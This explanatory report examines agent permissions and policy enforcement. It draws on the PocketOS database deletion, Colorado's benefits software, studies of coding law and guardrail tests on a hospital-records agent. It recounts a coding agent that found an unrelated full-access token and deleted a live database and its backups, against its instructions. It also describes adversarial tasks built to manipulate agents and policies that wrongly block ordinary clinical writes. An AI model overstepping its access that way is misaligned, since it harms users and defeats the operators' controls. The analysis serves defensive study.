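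The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported at least two incidents at AWS involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim of a second event "entirely false", but the newspaper then repeated it. Amazon's denial refers to an event that "impacted AWS", which might not rule out an incident that did not reach customers, but the public evidence does not settle the matter. Amazon had good reason to blame the role, because it sells Kiro and, according to Engadget, had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI tools like it every week.

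Afterwards Amazon introduced "numerous safeguards". The only one it named in its statement was mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack observed that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access by an agent. Peer review may stop someone from using an overly broad role carelessly, but it does not narrow the role.

### The PocketOS domain token

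PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It looked for an access token to do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. A single request then took nine seconds to delete the live database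 and the backups stored with it. The newest usable backup was three months old. The following morning, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings.

Crane says PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains. Nobody there knew it could also delete storage, and Railway's website gave no warning when the company created it.

Crane also published the agent's explanation, which listed the rules it had broken, including an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model asked to account for a mistake can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. But if the agent quoted its instructions accurately, the case illustrates the difference between a rule in a prompt and a check outside the model. The deletion went through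 because the token permitted it, even though the prompt prohibited it.

Railway confirmed the central facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for the company. The agent found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live volume. The token had access to the entire account, the broadest scope available. Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, although deletions made through its website could be undone for 48 hours. Abdelwahab does not independently confirm why PocketOS had created the token, but Railway concedes that its process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

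The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane believed they had disappeared with the volume, as Railway's documentation implied they would. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). His mistake was understandable, since more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether recovery was possible.

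Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about whether PocketOS could have made a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that "the right scope existed" and describes tokens for an account, a workspace, a project or a single environment within a project. PocketOS needed to limit which actions the token could perform, and these scopes only limit where it works.

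| Scope of the token | Could it have deleted the live database? |
|---|---|
| Whole account | Yes, and it did |
| The workspace containing the database | Apparently yes |
| The project, live environment only | Apparently yes |
| The project, staging environment only | No |

A token for managing a live service's domains has to work in the live environment, so even the narrowest suitable scope would apparently have allowed the deletion. Railway offers more detailed permissions through a separate system, intended for outside applications that act on a user's behalf. Crane was wrong that ordinary tokens had no scopes, but right that none of the scopes matched the job. In the notation of the thumbnail example, the purpose required a small set of actions A on a few resources R. Railway let customers narrow R for ordinary tokens, but A always included every action.

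Railway has since made all deletions reversible for 48 hours, including those that programs request, and now delays the deletion of backups. It has also promised to reconsider how its website presents the choice of scope. These changes make a mistaken deletion much less damaging, but an agent with a token for the whole account can still request one. Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's own server for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed list of operations, and claims that an agent there cannot "go rogue". That is true only while the agent connects solely through that server. The PocketOS agent bypassed the safeguards on Railway's website by calling the underlying interface directly, and another agent could do the same with a token it found in a forgotten file.

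Crane accepted part of the blame, telling a critic that the company's mistake was "having a production key on our computer", according to PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026).

### When the holder looks for another route

The token had caused no harm while it sat in that file. When the agent ran into a mismatched credential, it searched unrelated files for a different key and tried it on a storage volume, even though no attacker had misled it. Few employees would have done that, and an employee would probably have asked a colleague for the right credential.

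This changes what a company has to check. Suppose an agent can reach n credentials, and credential i allows the set of requests Pᵢ. The agent can then make any request in

P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

One broad credential is enough to give an agent wide access, however carefully the company has restricted the others. A request refused under one credential can still succeed under another that allows it. A review therefore has to cover the agent's own role and every key in the files, settings and tools that the agent can read.

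Agents also use openings other than stray keys. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, models in the company's internal evaluations used various misconfigurations in their test environments, but did not compromise any outside system.

One response is to give agents their own permissions instead of those of the people they work for. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reported that AWS previewed separate identities for agents in December 2026. An agent like Kiro could then have a narrower role than the engineer who starts it, and the log would show which of them made a request. Separate identities would not have saved the PocketOS database, because the agent there used a credential that nobody had given it for the task.

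A prohibition attached to the thing at risk works better against that kind of search. In Cedar, a company could write:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"delete_volume",
  resource
)
when { resource.environment == "production" };
```

The rule doesn't specify a principal, so it applies to every identity, and switching credentials does not get around it. It works only if every way of deleting the volume goes through the engine. Even an administrator with a good reason to delete a live volume has to change the rule first, and the volume remains unprotected until somebody changes it back.

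## Benefit law turned into software rules

Governments publish the law on public benefits, so anyone can compare it with what the software does, whereas nobody outside Capital One or PocketOS could look up what the company had meant a credential to do. The law also binds the agency that runs the software, so a rule that departs from it is wrong even if the programmers wrote it on purpose.

In September 2004 Colorado replaced six older computer systems with the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS), which determines who qualifies for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and several other programs. A county caseworker enters the facts about a household, and a rules engine checks the application against a coded version of federal and state law. A policy engine checks an AI agent's tool calls in much the same way.

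### The law beside the code

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, reported that programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into CBMS. Citron, a law professor, argues that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, and that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review the changes. Three of the Colorado errors are clear enough to put next to the law:

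| What the law said | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Patients in a Medicaid program for breast cancer faced no such income and asset limits | Applied limits and ended their coverage |
| Colorado allowed food stamps for people with earlier drug convictions | Refused them |
| A household may keep food stamps it receives while a change in its circumstances is still being reported and processed | Billed the household for them |

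The first two examples come from *The Automated Administrative State* (Citron and Calo, 2020). In the cancer case, the code contained a condition that appeared in neither federal nor state law. The drug rule may instead have come from a missing exception. A 1996 federal law barred people with drug felonies from food stamps but let states opt out, so a programmer who worked from the federal text alone would have produced this error. CBMS also made caseworkers ask applicants whether they were "beggars", which no law required.

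The third error is the best documented. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which pays for food stamps, described it in *Electronic Benefits Transfer System* (2008). Under the "10-10-11 rule", a household has 10 days to report a change, the agency has 10 days to act on it, and the household then gets 11 days' notice. Suppose someone starts a better-paid job on March 5. The 31 days run until April 5, so the household owes nothing back for a payment it receives on April 1. The programmers had left this period out of CBMS, so it could treat the payment as a debt. If the change missed a processing cutoff on the 20th of the month, the false debt could cover two months.

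Officials in Jefferson County checked a random sample of 30 outstanding debts and found that 14 were invalid for this reason. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%, but even 30% would be a high error rate. The county had almost 17,000 more potential debts waiting for review, worth about $6.4 million, and a caseworker could need several hours to check each one.

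CBMS also overpaid recipients. When a caseworker adjusted a household's benefits, the software failed to subtract what the household had already received. For example, if the correct amount rose from $200 to $250, the software could pay another $250 instead of $50. This flaw and caseworkers' mistakes led to $11.1 million in overpayments in fiscal year 2005, and the federal government billed Colorado for that amount.

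Federal officials noticed a rise in spending within a month of the CBMS launch, although Saltzer and Schroeder's argument would predict that overpayments, which are wrong permits, would stay hidden longer than wrong denials. The officials later compared the record of what each household was authorized to receive with the record of what the state had paid. Most of the firewall and cloud cases lack a second record like this. The people whom CBMS wrongly refused also had none, and some never received a notice of the decision.

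McCubbrey and Fukami describe a letter in which county representatives had warned about the error rate when future users tested the system.

### How many rules were wrong

When Citron and Calo returned to the figure of 900 in 2020, they described "over 900 rules" that had never gone through public rulemaking, the process in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. This is different from claiming that the rules misstated the law, because a programmer's rule can match the law without going through this process and can be coded badly even after going through it. Neither official review establishes whether the rules matched the law, since the federal auditors examined payments and debts, and state reviewers examined decisions about individual people.

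The software looks much better in *Medicaid Eligibility Quality Control*, a review by the Colorado Department of Health Care Policy and Financing. The review covers 234 randomly chosen cases from March 2006 to February 2007 in which Colorado had refused or ended coverage under Medicaid or the state's children's health plan.

| Problem | Cases out of 234 |
|---|---|
| The software reached a wrong decision from the data it had | 1 |
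| A caseworker entered data incorrectly | 22 |
| The application took too long | 17 |
| The notice was missing, late or inaccurate | 37 |

One case in 234 is 0.4%, and a sample of this size is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. A rate that low is possible even if hundreds of rules were wrong, because a wrong rule affects only the cases it applies to. A random sample of 234 might include nobody in the breast cancer program. The review also began about 18 months after the launch, when the state had already made many corrections, and it left out food stamps.

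The table also understates the software's share of the errors. Most of the faulty notices came from CBMS, which in 27 cases did not warn people far enough in advance. The law also requires timely notice, so software that fails to give it has a coding error even when the decision to end coverage is correct.

Some of the caseworkers' errors, however, probably did not cause wrong refusals. A common error was recording someone paid every two weeks as paid twice a month. For a worker who earns $1,000 per paycheck, this lowers the recorded annual income from $26,000 to $24,000, so it cannot explain why a household was refused for having too much income.

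The software's one wrong decision involved a miscalculated income. In a further small sample, the department found signs that CBMS had misapplied a formula for how much of an applicant's income to ignore. Suppose the limit is $500 a month and the formula excludes $90. An applicant who earns $550 has a counted income of $460 and should qualify, but fails if the software skips the subtraction. The department thought this had affected a modest number of applicants. Most got coverage by another route, and a few got none.

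Any count of errors by cause depends partly on who classified them, because even the division between software errors and human errors was open to dispute. In December 2004 a court barred Colorado from recovering overpayments from recipients when a county's director blamed CBMS for them. According to the USDA Office of Inspector General, many counties then classified caseworkers' typing mistakes as system errors, reasoning that the system had overloaded the staff.

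Colorado still uses CBMS, and its programming errors can take months to fix, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025). In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly passed a law to replace the technology as part of a redesign due by July 2028.

### Several people code the same law

Colorado's record shows that a translation can go badly wrong, but it doesn't show how much of the trouble came from rushed work and how much from the task itself. Separating the two causes requires several people to translate the same text. Something like this happens routinely in the United States. The Beeck Center's *Benefit Eligibility Rules* (2022) points out that states and other organizations each write their own code for the same benefit programs and leave much of the interpretation to whoever builds the software. Researchers have also had several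 people translate the same text under controlled conditions.

Witt, Huggins, Governatori and colleagues ran a two-week experiment in Australia in which participants with legal training each turned the same provisions of the country's Copyright Act 1968 into executable rules (*Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code*, 2021). The participants' rules were significantly more similar when they first agreed on the "atoms", the basic legal terms used to build the rules, and then worked alone.

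The coders still made different choices. Witt and colleagues give three likely reasons, which are the difficulty of interpreting statutes, differences in how finely the coders divided a provision, and the features of the coding language. Dividing a provision differently need not change the result, since one coder may write a single long rule where another writes five short ones, and both versions can give the same answer in every case. Similarity between the coded texts is therefore an imperfect measure of whether the coders agree about the law.

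The differences in interpretation matter more. A longer article by the same group, *Encoding Legislation* (2023), describes sentences that can be parsed in more than one way and provisions whose meaning depends on another part of the Act or on another document.

The Act's exception for research and study shows how coders could part ways. It permits "fair" copying without defining the word, and lists factors to weigh, such as the effect on the market for the work. It also says that copying a "reasonable portion" counts as fair. For a typical book, that means up to 10% of the pages, or a single chapter even if the chapter is longer. Three people might code this as follows:

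- Coder A allows copying for study up to 10% of the pages.
- Coder B allows up to 10% or one chapter, and refuses everything else.
- Coder C allows up to 10% or one chapter, and sends everything else to a person who weighs the factors.

A student who copies a 30-page chapter from a 200-page book has taken 15%. Coder A's rule refuses this, and the other two allow it. If the student instead copies 25 pages spread over several chapters, A's and B's rules refuse, and C's rule refers the case to a person. Coder A missed an alternative stated in the Act. Coder B made the subtler mistake of treating a guaranteed minimum as a maximum, although the Act allows more copying if it is fair. Coder C's rule is faithful to the text, but it does not produce an answer by itself.

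Programmers can interpret even a numerical rule differently. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed limits and recorded speeds from a real car journey of about an hour. Working separately, each wrote a program to issue speeding tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. If a car speeds for three minutes and the sensor takes a reading every second, one program may issue 180 tickets, another may treat the whole stretch as one offense, and a third may allow a small margin and issue none. The programmers all had the same speed limits, but they had to decide what the law left out, such as when one offense ends and the next begins.

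Some of the programmers in that study were told to follow the letter of the law and others to follow its intent, and the second group's programs issued far fewer tickets. A third group worked from a detailed specification that lawyers had reviewed, and their programs still differed from one another, though by less.

Adding legal experts to software teams worked poorly as a way to prevent errors in *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik, Banovic and colleagues, 2024). Fifteen teams tried to turn a US bankruptcy statute into software. Nine had only computer scientists, and six also had legal experts. Even in the mixed teams, most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, often by applying a harsher standard than the law does. The participants did not recognize the errors in their own tools.

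### When disagreement is not a mistake

Disagreement between coders may reveal a problem in the legal text. If a provision has two reasonable readings, two competent people can choose differently without either being wrong. In the speeding experiment, for example, the statute did not specify how to count offenses, so there was no basis for calling one method an error.

But the reply covers only some of the cases. Coder A's rule is wrong on any reading of the copyright exception. Colorado's limits for cancer patients were also wrong, because no ambiguous phrase in the law could have produced them. Comparing the programs is not enough to tell such errors from disagreements over ambiguous wording, so someone has to work out what the text means.

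Witt and colleagues separate coding validation from legal alignment. Coding validation checks, partly by hand and partly with software, whether the rules follow the coding language and the agreed conventions. Legal alignment compares the rules with the meaning that a court would give the statute. Many of the coders' difficulties could be resolved this way. Others, such as whether a particular act of copying is fair, could not be settled in advance because they depended on the facts of a future case.

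If all the coders agree beforehand on one definition of "fair", their programs will match, but that similarity can hide the fact that the law is still ambiguous and that the coders have made a choice that properly belongs to a court. A company's refund rule is easier to settle because the head of support can simply say what "small" means, provided the coder notices the question and asks.

### A human baseline

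Language models now also do this translation. The Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* covers four experiments on turning food stamp and Medicaid policy into code. A model's error rate is hard to interpret without the error rate of people coding the same text, and the experiments with human coders suggest how to make that comparison.

Suppose two people code the same rule, and a researcher runs both versions on the same test cases. Let d be the share of cases in which the versions give different answers, and let e₁ and e₂ be the shares that each version gets wrong. If every case has one correct answer, allow or deny, then at least one version is wrong wherever they differ. Therefore

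d ≤ e₁ + e₂

If the two versions differ in 20% of cases, at least one of them is wrong in 10% of cases or more. The formula gives no upper limit on errors, because two coders can make the same mistake. If both overlook a state's exception for people with drug convictions, d (the share of cases where the versions differ) is zero, and both programs refuse people who qualify. This is a practical concern because so many teams in the bankruptcy study erred in the same direction.

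The formula also fails for cases that have no settled answer. A fair test has to set these aside or report them separately, and experts should identify them before seeing what the coders wrote. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a case ambiguous whenever a good coder gets it wrong.

None of the studies gives a human error rate that would apply to other texts. Their results depended on whether the coders had agreed on terms or received a specification, so a model that gets a list of definitions should be compared with people who had the same list. The reference answer also needs more than one author. If a researcher scores a model against one lawyer's version, each mismatch could be the model's error, the lawyer's error or a second reasonable reading. If a second lawyer, working alone, matches the first in 85% of cases, a model that also matches in 85% has done about as well as the second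 lawyer by that measure, and calling it "15% wrong" would be misleading.

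## A hospital-records agent under an 88-rule policy

In 2026 two teams enforced the same written policy on the same kind of AI agent, an assistant that reads and updates hospital records. One team wrote its checks by hand, and the agent completed at least as many tasks as before. The other team had language models translate the policy into Cedar, and the resulting rules blocked almost every run in which the agent tried to change a record, including runs on ordinary tasks that doctors had written.

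### A policy that no hospital wrote

Both teams used a test that Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025) built at Stanford and described in *MedAgentBench*. Two doctors wrote its 300 tasks, which concern 100 patients with realistic records. In one, a clinician gives a patient's record number, reports a blood pressure of 118/77 and asks the agent to document it. Other tasks are to look up a lab result, order potassium if the patient's level is low, or refer the patient to a surgeon. Half of the tasks require only reading the record, and the other half require changing it. The agent can send a request to read or write data, or finish with an answer. Its instructions forbid any other text, so it cannot ask the clinician a question.

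The benchmark tests competence and has no safety rules. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, wanted to know how many of an agent's safety rules ordinary program code could enforce. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found only seven that stated rules precise enough to check. To add a medical case, they had models write a policy for MedAgentBench in two stages:

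- GPT-5.2 worked from a description of the assistant and its tools, and drafted 50 rules.
- An automated hazard analysis, which works back from possible harms to the rules that would prevent them, produced 5,138 candidates. The researchers sampled 205, had a model merge them into 77, drew 20 at random and split those into single requirements. After removing duplicates, they had 38 more rules.

Hong and colleagues automated these steps to keep their own preferences out, and they acknowledge that the process involved no expert judgment. Automation also left nobody responsible for the policy, so if a rule's wording is unclear, there is no hospital manager to ask what the rule is for.

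### The 65 rules without a check

The researchers coded 23 of the 88 rules. The first version of their paper, *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, has the figures for the rest:

| Group | Rules |
|---|---|
| Coded by hand | 23 |
| Outside the agent's control, or not really a rule | 31 |
| Impossible for program code to guarantee | 23 |
| Enforceable, but only with medical knowledge the team lacked | 10 |
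| Already enforced by the benchmark | 1 |

The 31 rules in the second row include requirements on the wider system, such as a ban on permanently storing personal information. They also include rules that the drafting model made up and the agent's tools could not carry out.

The rules that code cannot guarantee mostly concern what the agent says or how it reasons. A program can refuse a medication order, but it cannot ensure that the agent stays neutral in tone or never invents a fact. Amazon publishes a similar list for its own translation tool. Rewriting makes some of these rules enforceable. In an airline example from Hong and colleagues, an agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". But a customer who writes "Will you pay for my hotel?" has also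 asked for compensation, and the rewritten rule would wrongly block it.

The ten rules that needed medical knowledge included, for example, which dosage units suit which drugs. A medical expert could have listed them, so the gaps came from the team's makeup rather than a limit of the method.

### Results with the hand-written checks

Hong and colleagues ran the agent on GPT-5 with the full policy in its prompt. Their version of the benchmark adds a user who talks with the agent, played by another language model that knows the patient's details. They compared three sets of tools: two general tools for reading and writing ("raw"), eight specific tools ("baseline"), and the same eight tools with the 23 checks added. They also had a model write adversarial tasks, in which the user tries to manipulate the agent into breaking one of the 23 rules, and tested the agent on 50 of them.

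| Tools | Unsafe runs, ordinary tasks | Unsafe runs, adversarial tasks | Success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 39% | 78% | 64% |
| Baseline | 23% | 62% | 59% |
| With 23 checks | 0% | 0% | 67% |

A run counts as unsafe if it includes at least one tool call that one of the 23 checks would refuse, or for which the agent could not supply the information the check needs. An unsafe run would not necessarily have harmed a patient. The zeros are guaranteed because the checks refuse exactly those calls, and they are not evidence about the other 65 rules. The first two rows show that putting the rules in the prompt guarantees little, since the agent still broke at least one in a large share of runs.

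The success rates are more informative, because many developers expect strict checks to make an agent less useful. The gain over the baseline tools was statistically significant, but the gain over the raw tools could be chance (p = 0.27). The researchers attribute the gains to the error message that came with each refusal, which identified the rule the call had broken. The agent could correct the call and try again, and it often went on to complete the task.

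### A generator and two critics

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, gave the same policy to a pipeline that writes Cedar automatically. They work at Sondera, a company that develops policy enforcement for agents. Their method is a generator-and-critic loop, in which one model proposes rules and separate checks send them back for repair:

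1. A program builds a Cedar schema from the definitions of the agent's tools.
2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro receives the schema, the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and the written policy, and proposes a set of Cedar rules.
3. A deterministic critic, built on Cedar's own software, checks the syntax, compares the rules with the schema, and looks for rules that conflict or have no effect. It returns any errors to the generator, which gets up to three retries.
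4. A model critic, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the rules with the original text and grades them against a rubric. A second call to the same model checks the grading.
5. The comments go back to the generator, and the loop repeats until the rules are good enough.

The paper is unclear about how much power the model critic has. According to a diagram's caption, the rules must pass both critics, but the main text mentions only a quality threshold in the deterministic step.

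The published policy has one permit that allows every request and 39 forbids that take requests away. If R is the set of all possible requests, the permit set is

P = R \ (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ F₃₉)

This is the opposite of denial by default, so a missing forbid leaves a wrong permit.

Because Cedar checks each request by itself, a separate helper program scans the earlier conversation and sets flags that the rules can test. In simplified form, one rule is:

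```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
  context.tool == "post_observation" &&
  context.session.pending_write_confirmed == false
};
```

The Cedar rule is easy to read, but the helper program determines what counts as confirmation. It sets the confirmation flag to true if the agent has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user's latest message confirms them. For medication orders, according to a comment in the rules, the program searches the user's messages for patterns such as "allergy", "checked" or "none". Depending on the exact pattern, "I haven't checked her allergies" might count as confirmation that someone has checked them. The deterministic critic cannot catch this mistake because it analyzes only the Cedar rules. It would also miss a misspelled tool name in a rule like the one above, because the schema treats the name as ordinary text.

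### What the policy blocked

Mondl and colleagues tested the policy by replaying recorded runs through the Cedar engine and counting the runs it blocked.

| Recorded runs | Blocked, all runs | Blocked, runs that tried to write |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, raw tools | 91 of 300 (30%) | 89 of 89 (100%) |
| Ordinary, baseline tools | 173 of 300 (58%) | 79 of 84 (94%) |
| Ordinary, with 23 checks | 167 of 300 (56%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |
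| Adversarial, raw tools | 36 of 50 (72%) | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| Adversarial, baseline tools | 41 of 50 (82%) | 33 of 33 (100%) |
| Adversarial, with 23 checks | 42 of 49 (86%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |

Across the adversarial rows, the policy blocked all 99 runs that tried to write. Open Source For You's *Sondera Open Sources AI Agent Policy Enforcement Harness* reported this as blocking all 99 "adversarial unsafe write attempts", but the study counted runs, and nobody judged whether each write was unsafe. On the ordinary tasks, the same policy blocked 253 of the 259 runs that tried to write, or 98%. It therefore hardly distinguished between a user trying to manipulate the agent and a doctor recording a blood pressure, and its results were close to those of a single rule that refused every write.

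Mondl and colleagues state that they measured coverage of the policy, not the agent's usefulness. They attribute their high block rates to covering more of the 88 rules than Hong and colleagues, who coded 23. A high block rate is weak evidence of broader coverage, because one very strict rule can block as many runs as dozens of reasonable ones. Only 19 of the 39 forbid rules trace back to the written policy. One Cedar rule can cover several requirements, so the 19 and the 23 are not directly comparable, but Mondl and colleagues never report how many of the 88 rules their policy covers.

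### Confirmation from a user who may not exist

Four rules fired more often than any others:

| Rule | Times fired | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a write | 416 | Written policy |
| Get confirmation of the content before a write | 416 | Written policy |
| Stop after a tool error | 346 | Written policy |
| An order's priority must be "stat" (immediate) | 280 | Program code |

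The first two rules have identical counts because both test the same flag, so they are effectively one check. They also appear to be the only rules for writes that name the general writing tool, so they probably caused most of the 89 blocks among the raw runs.

In the original benchmark, nobody could have given this confirmation. The agent may output only its requests and its final answer, and no clinician is there to reply. The rule works only if the agent and clinician can converse, so without a conversation it wrongly blocks every legitimate change to a record. For example, the agent would have to refuse a clinician who asked it to document a reading of 118/77, even if the same message included the patient's record number.

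The version that Hong and colleagues built does have a user. Mondl and colleagues say their recordings come from the original benchmark, but the adversarial tasks and two of the three sets of tools exist only in the later version, so the recordings probably come from that one. The rule counts also suggest that a user was present. A check on how medication orders identify the drug fired 63 times, so the runs contain at least 63 medication orders, but the rule requiring the user to confirm an allergy check fired only three times. For most of these orders, the user had apparently written something that the helper program accepted as confirmation, unless the program matched words in the task itself.

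Even with a user present, a recorded agent cannot respond to a refusal. A live agent blocked by the confirmation rule could restate the patient's details, wait for the user to confirm and try again. The replay counts such a run as blocked, so the block rates do not show how many tasks a live agent would have failed.

If the recordings are the runs that Hong and colleagues scored, many of the runs that the Cedar policy blocked had succeeded. With the 23 hand-written checks in place, the agent succeeded on 67% of the 300 ordinary tasks, or about 201, and failed on about 99. The Cedar policy blocked 167 of these runs. Even if it blocked every failure, about 68 of the blocked runs had completed the doctor's task correctly, and any changes they made had passed the 23 checks.

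Blocking those runs may still be faithful to the written policy, since an agent that enters the right blood pressure without asking has broken the confirmation rule. No clinician reviewed the blocked requests, and the policy has no owner who could explain its purpose, so it is unclear whether a hospital would want them blocked. The share of wrong denials could be small if a hospital wants confirmation before every entry, but otherwise it could be more than half.

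Neither critic could detect the problem. The deterministic critic can establish that a write is possible when the flag is true, but not whether the flag will ever be true in practice. The model critic compares a rule with its source text, and this rule matches its source. A check in *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) could help. The system also derives "floors", sets of requests that the finished policy must allow, and rejects any policy that refuses any of those requests.

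### One error and the agent must stop

Under the written rule about tool errors, the agent must stop, report the failure and propose safe next steps without guessing the results. The Cedar version blocks every further tool call, including reads, while a flag shows that the last call failed. If the agent mistypes a date in a search, it can't correct the date and search again. Unless the helper program has another way to clear the flag, the agent can do nothing more for that patient. The word "stop" supports this reading, but a hospital would probably prefer an agent that can fix its own typing errors. If the helper program treats a refusal as a tool error, the rule would also forbid the kind of recovery that Hong and colleagues credit for their agent's success.

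This rule may explain a result that contradicts the paper's own text. Mondl and colleagues say that the policy cannot block a run that never tries to write, but subtracting the columns of their results shows that it did. With the baseline tools, the policy blocked 94 of the 216 ordinary runs that made no attempt to write, and with the 23 checks it blocked 82 of 214.

Another likely cause is a limit on how much data the agent may request. The written policy tells the agent to retrieve only what it needs. The Cedar rule refuses any search for more than 50 results. Its comments describe this number as a heuristic, chosen because legitimate searches in the recordings usually asked for ten or fewer. In one type of task, an agent that requests up to 100 glucose readings to calculate a daily average breaks this rule even if it needs them all.

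### Rules that existed only in program code

Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 copy the other 20 forbids from the program code for Hong and colleagues' checks, because nobody could derive them from the policy text alone. These 20 forbids account for about a third of all the times a rule fired.

Most of them concern the format of an entry. For example, a blood pressure reading needs a category and a timestamp, and a medication order has to identify the drug by a code from a particular list. People who write policies for hospital staff seldom mention these details because the on-screen forms handle them, so a translator working only from the handbook will miss them.

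Copying rules from code has its own risk, because the code shows what a program refuses but often not why. The rule about priority is an example. The written policy says that the agent should mark an order as "stat" only if the user asks for urgency, and one Cedar rule enforces this. A second rule, copied from the code, refuses any order whose stated priority is *not* "stat". Together they have this effect when a clinician asks for an ordinary referral:

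| Priority on the order | Decision |
|---|---|
| "stat" | Refused, because the clinician did not ask for urgency |
| "routine" | Refused, because the priority is not "stat" |
| Left blank | Neither rule objects |

According to a comment beside the second rule, the rule reflects the shape of the benchmark's data. In a real hospital, it would almost certainly be wrong to deny a referral because someone had correctly labeled it routine. A search for outright contradictions would not flag the two rules, because an order with no stated priority satisfies both.

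The rules on dates conflict with the policy more directly. The written policy lets the agent backdate an entry if the user explicitly tells it to, but a rule copied from the code blocks any observation whose timestamp is more than an hour from the current time. If a nurse asks the agent at 10:15 to enter a reading under its true time of 8:00, the rule blocks the entry even though the policy allows it.

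### When developers switch the rules off

Mondl and colleagues report from field tests of their system that people in high-stakes settings tend to write overly restrictive policies, which make the agent so much less useful that developers disable the protection entirely. The researchers give no figures, but a policy that blocks 98% of the runs that attempt a write gives developers an obvious reason to disable it.

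A developer under pressure can do a lot of damage by deleting rules from this policy. Removing the two confirmation rules would let the agent make any change that the other 37 forbid rules don't cover, without asking anyone. Removing all 39 would leave only the permit that allows everything. If the policy instead listed the writes the agent may make, deleting a rule would reduce the agent's access.

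Mondl and colleagues rely on the model critic to detect policies that are too strict to be practical. But a critic that has only the policy text and the proposed rules can miss that a rule requires confirmation when nobody is there to give it. Running the agent live on ordinary tasks, as Hong and colleagues did for about $80 per benchmark run, would have exposed the problem before any developer had a reason to turn the policy off.

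## Amazon's translation of a bank's written rules

Amazon sells a tool that does much the same job as the pipeline Mondl and colleagues built for the hospital agent. A company supplies its rules in English, and a language model translates them into formal policy. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an AWS post from August 2026, demonstrates the tool on the rules of an invented retail bank. The post prints each English sentence next to the resulting formula, so readers can check the translation by hand and see that some formulas are not what the bank would expect.

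The tool is part of AgentCore Policy, which Amazon introduced in preview in December 2025. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release on March 3. At that point the tool translated English into Cedar. The August update added Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with rules about sequences of actions.

### Rules about earlier actions

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it misses problems that appear only across several requests. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes how an agent could look up one customer's account and then transfer money to a different account number, or place a series of orders that each fall below the approval threshold.

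A Dogwood rule can also test what has happened earlier in the same session. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, AgentCore keeps this history as three kinds of event:

- A *request* contains the arguments of a tool call.
- A *response* means that the tool finished successfully, and also contains its results.
- An *error* means that the engine denied the call or the tool failed.

The condition "formerly within 15m" is true if a matching event occurred in the last 15 minutes. Other operators count events, add up amounts, or test whether anything has happened since a given event. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that the engine first evaluates these conditions against the event history, then passes the results to Cedar, which makes the decision. Cedar still denies requests by default, and a forbid still overrides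 a permit.

### Four steps from document to policy

AWS describes the translation as a sequence of four steps:

1. The tool splits the document into single rules, since one numbered clause often contains several.
2. It sets aside the rules that Dogwood cannot express.
3. It translates the rest, using a schema of the agent's tools, their arguments and their results.
4. Dogwood's own software validates each formula. If it finds an error, the tool translates the rule again with the error message in view, for a limited number of rounds.

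The tool gives the customer a list of formulas with their source sentences and a list of the sentences it set aside. In the hospital study, a model called the second critic compared each rule with its source text. Amazon describes no equivalent, and the customer has to make that comparison.

Amazon also recommends cutting background and reasons from a document before submitting it, because the tool translates and does not summarize. This probably prevents some errors, but it removes the best evidence of what an ambiguous rule is for.

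### Four of the bank's rules

The bank's agent verifies callers, files disputes, refunds disputed charges, moves money between a customer's own accounts and asks supervisors for approval. Its rules come from a document that the compliance team already uses for human staff. The formulas below are condensed from the published ones.

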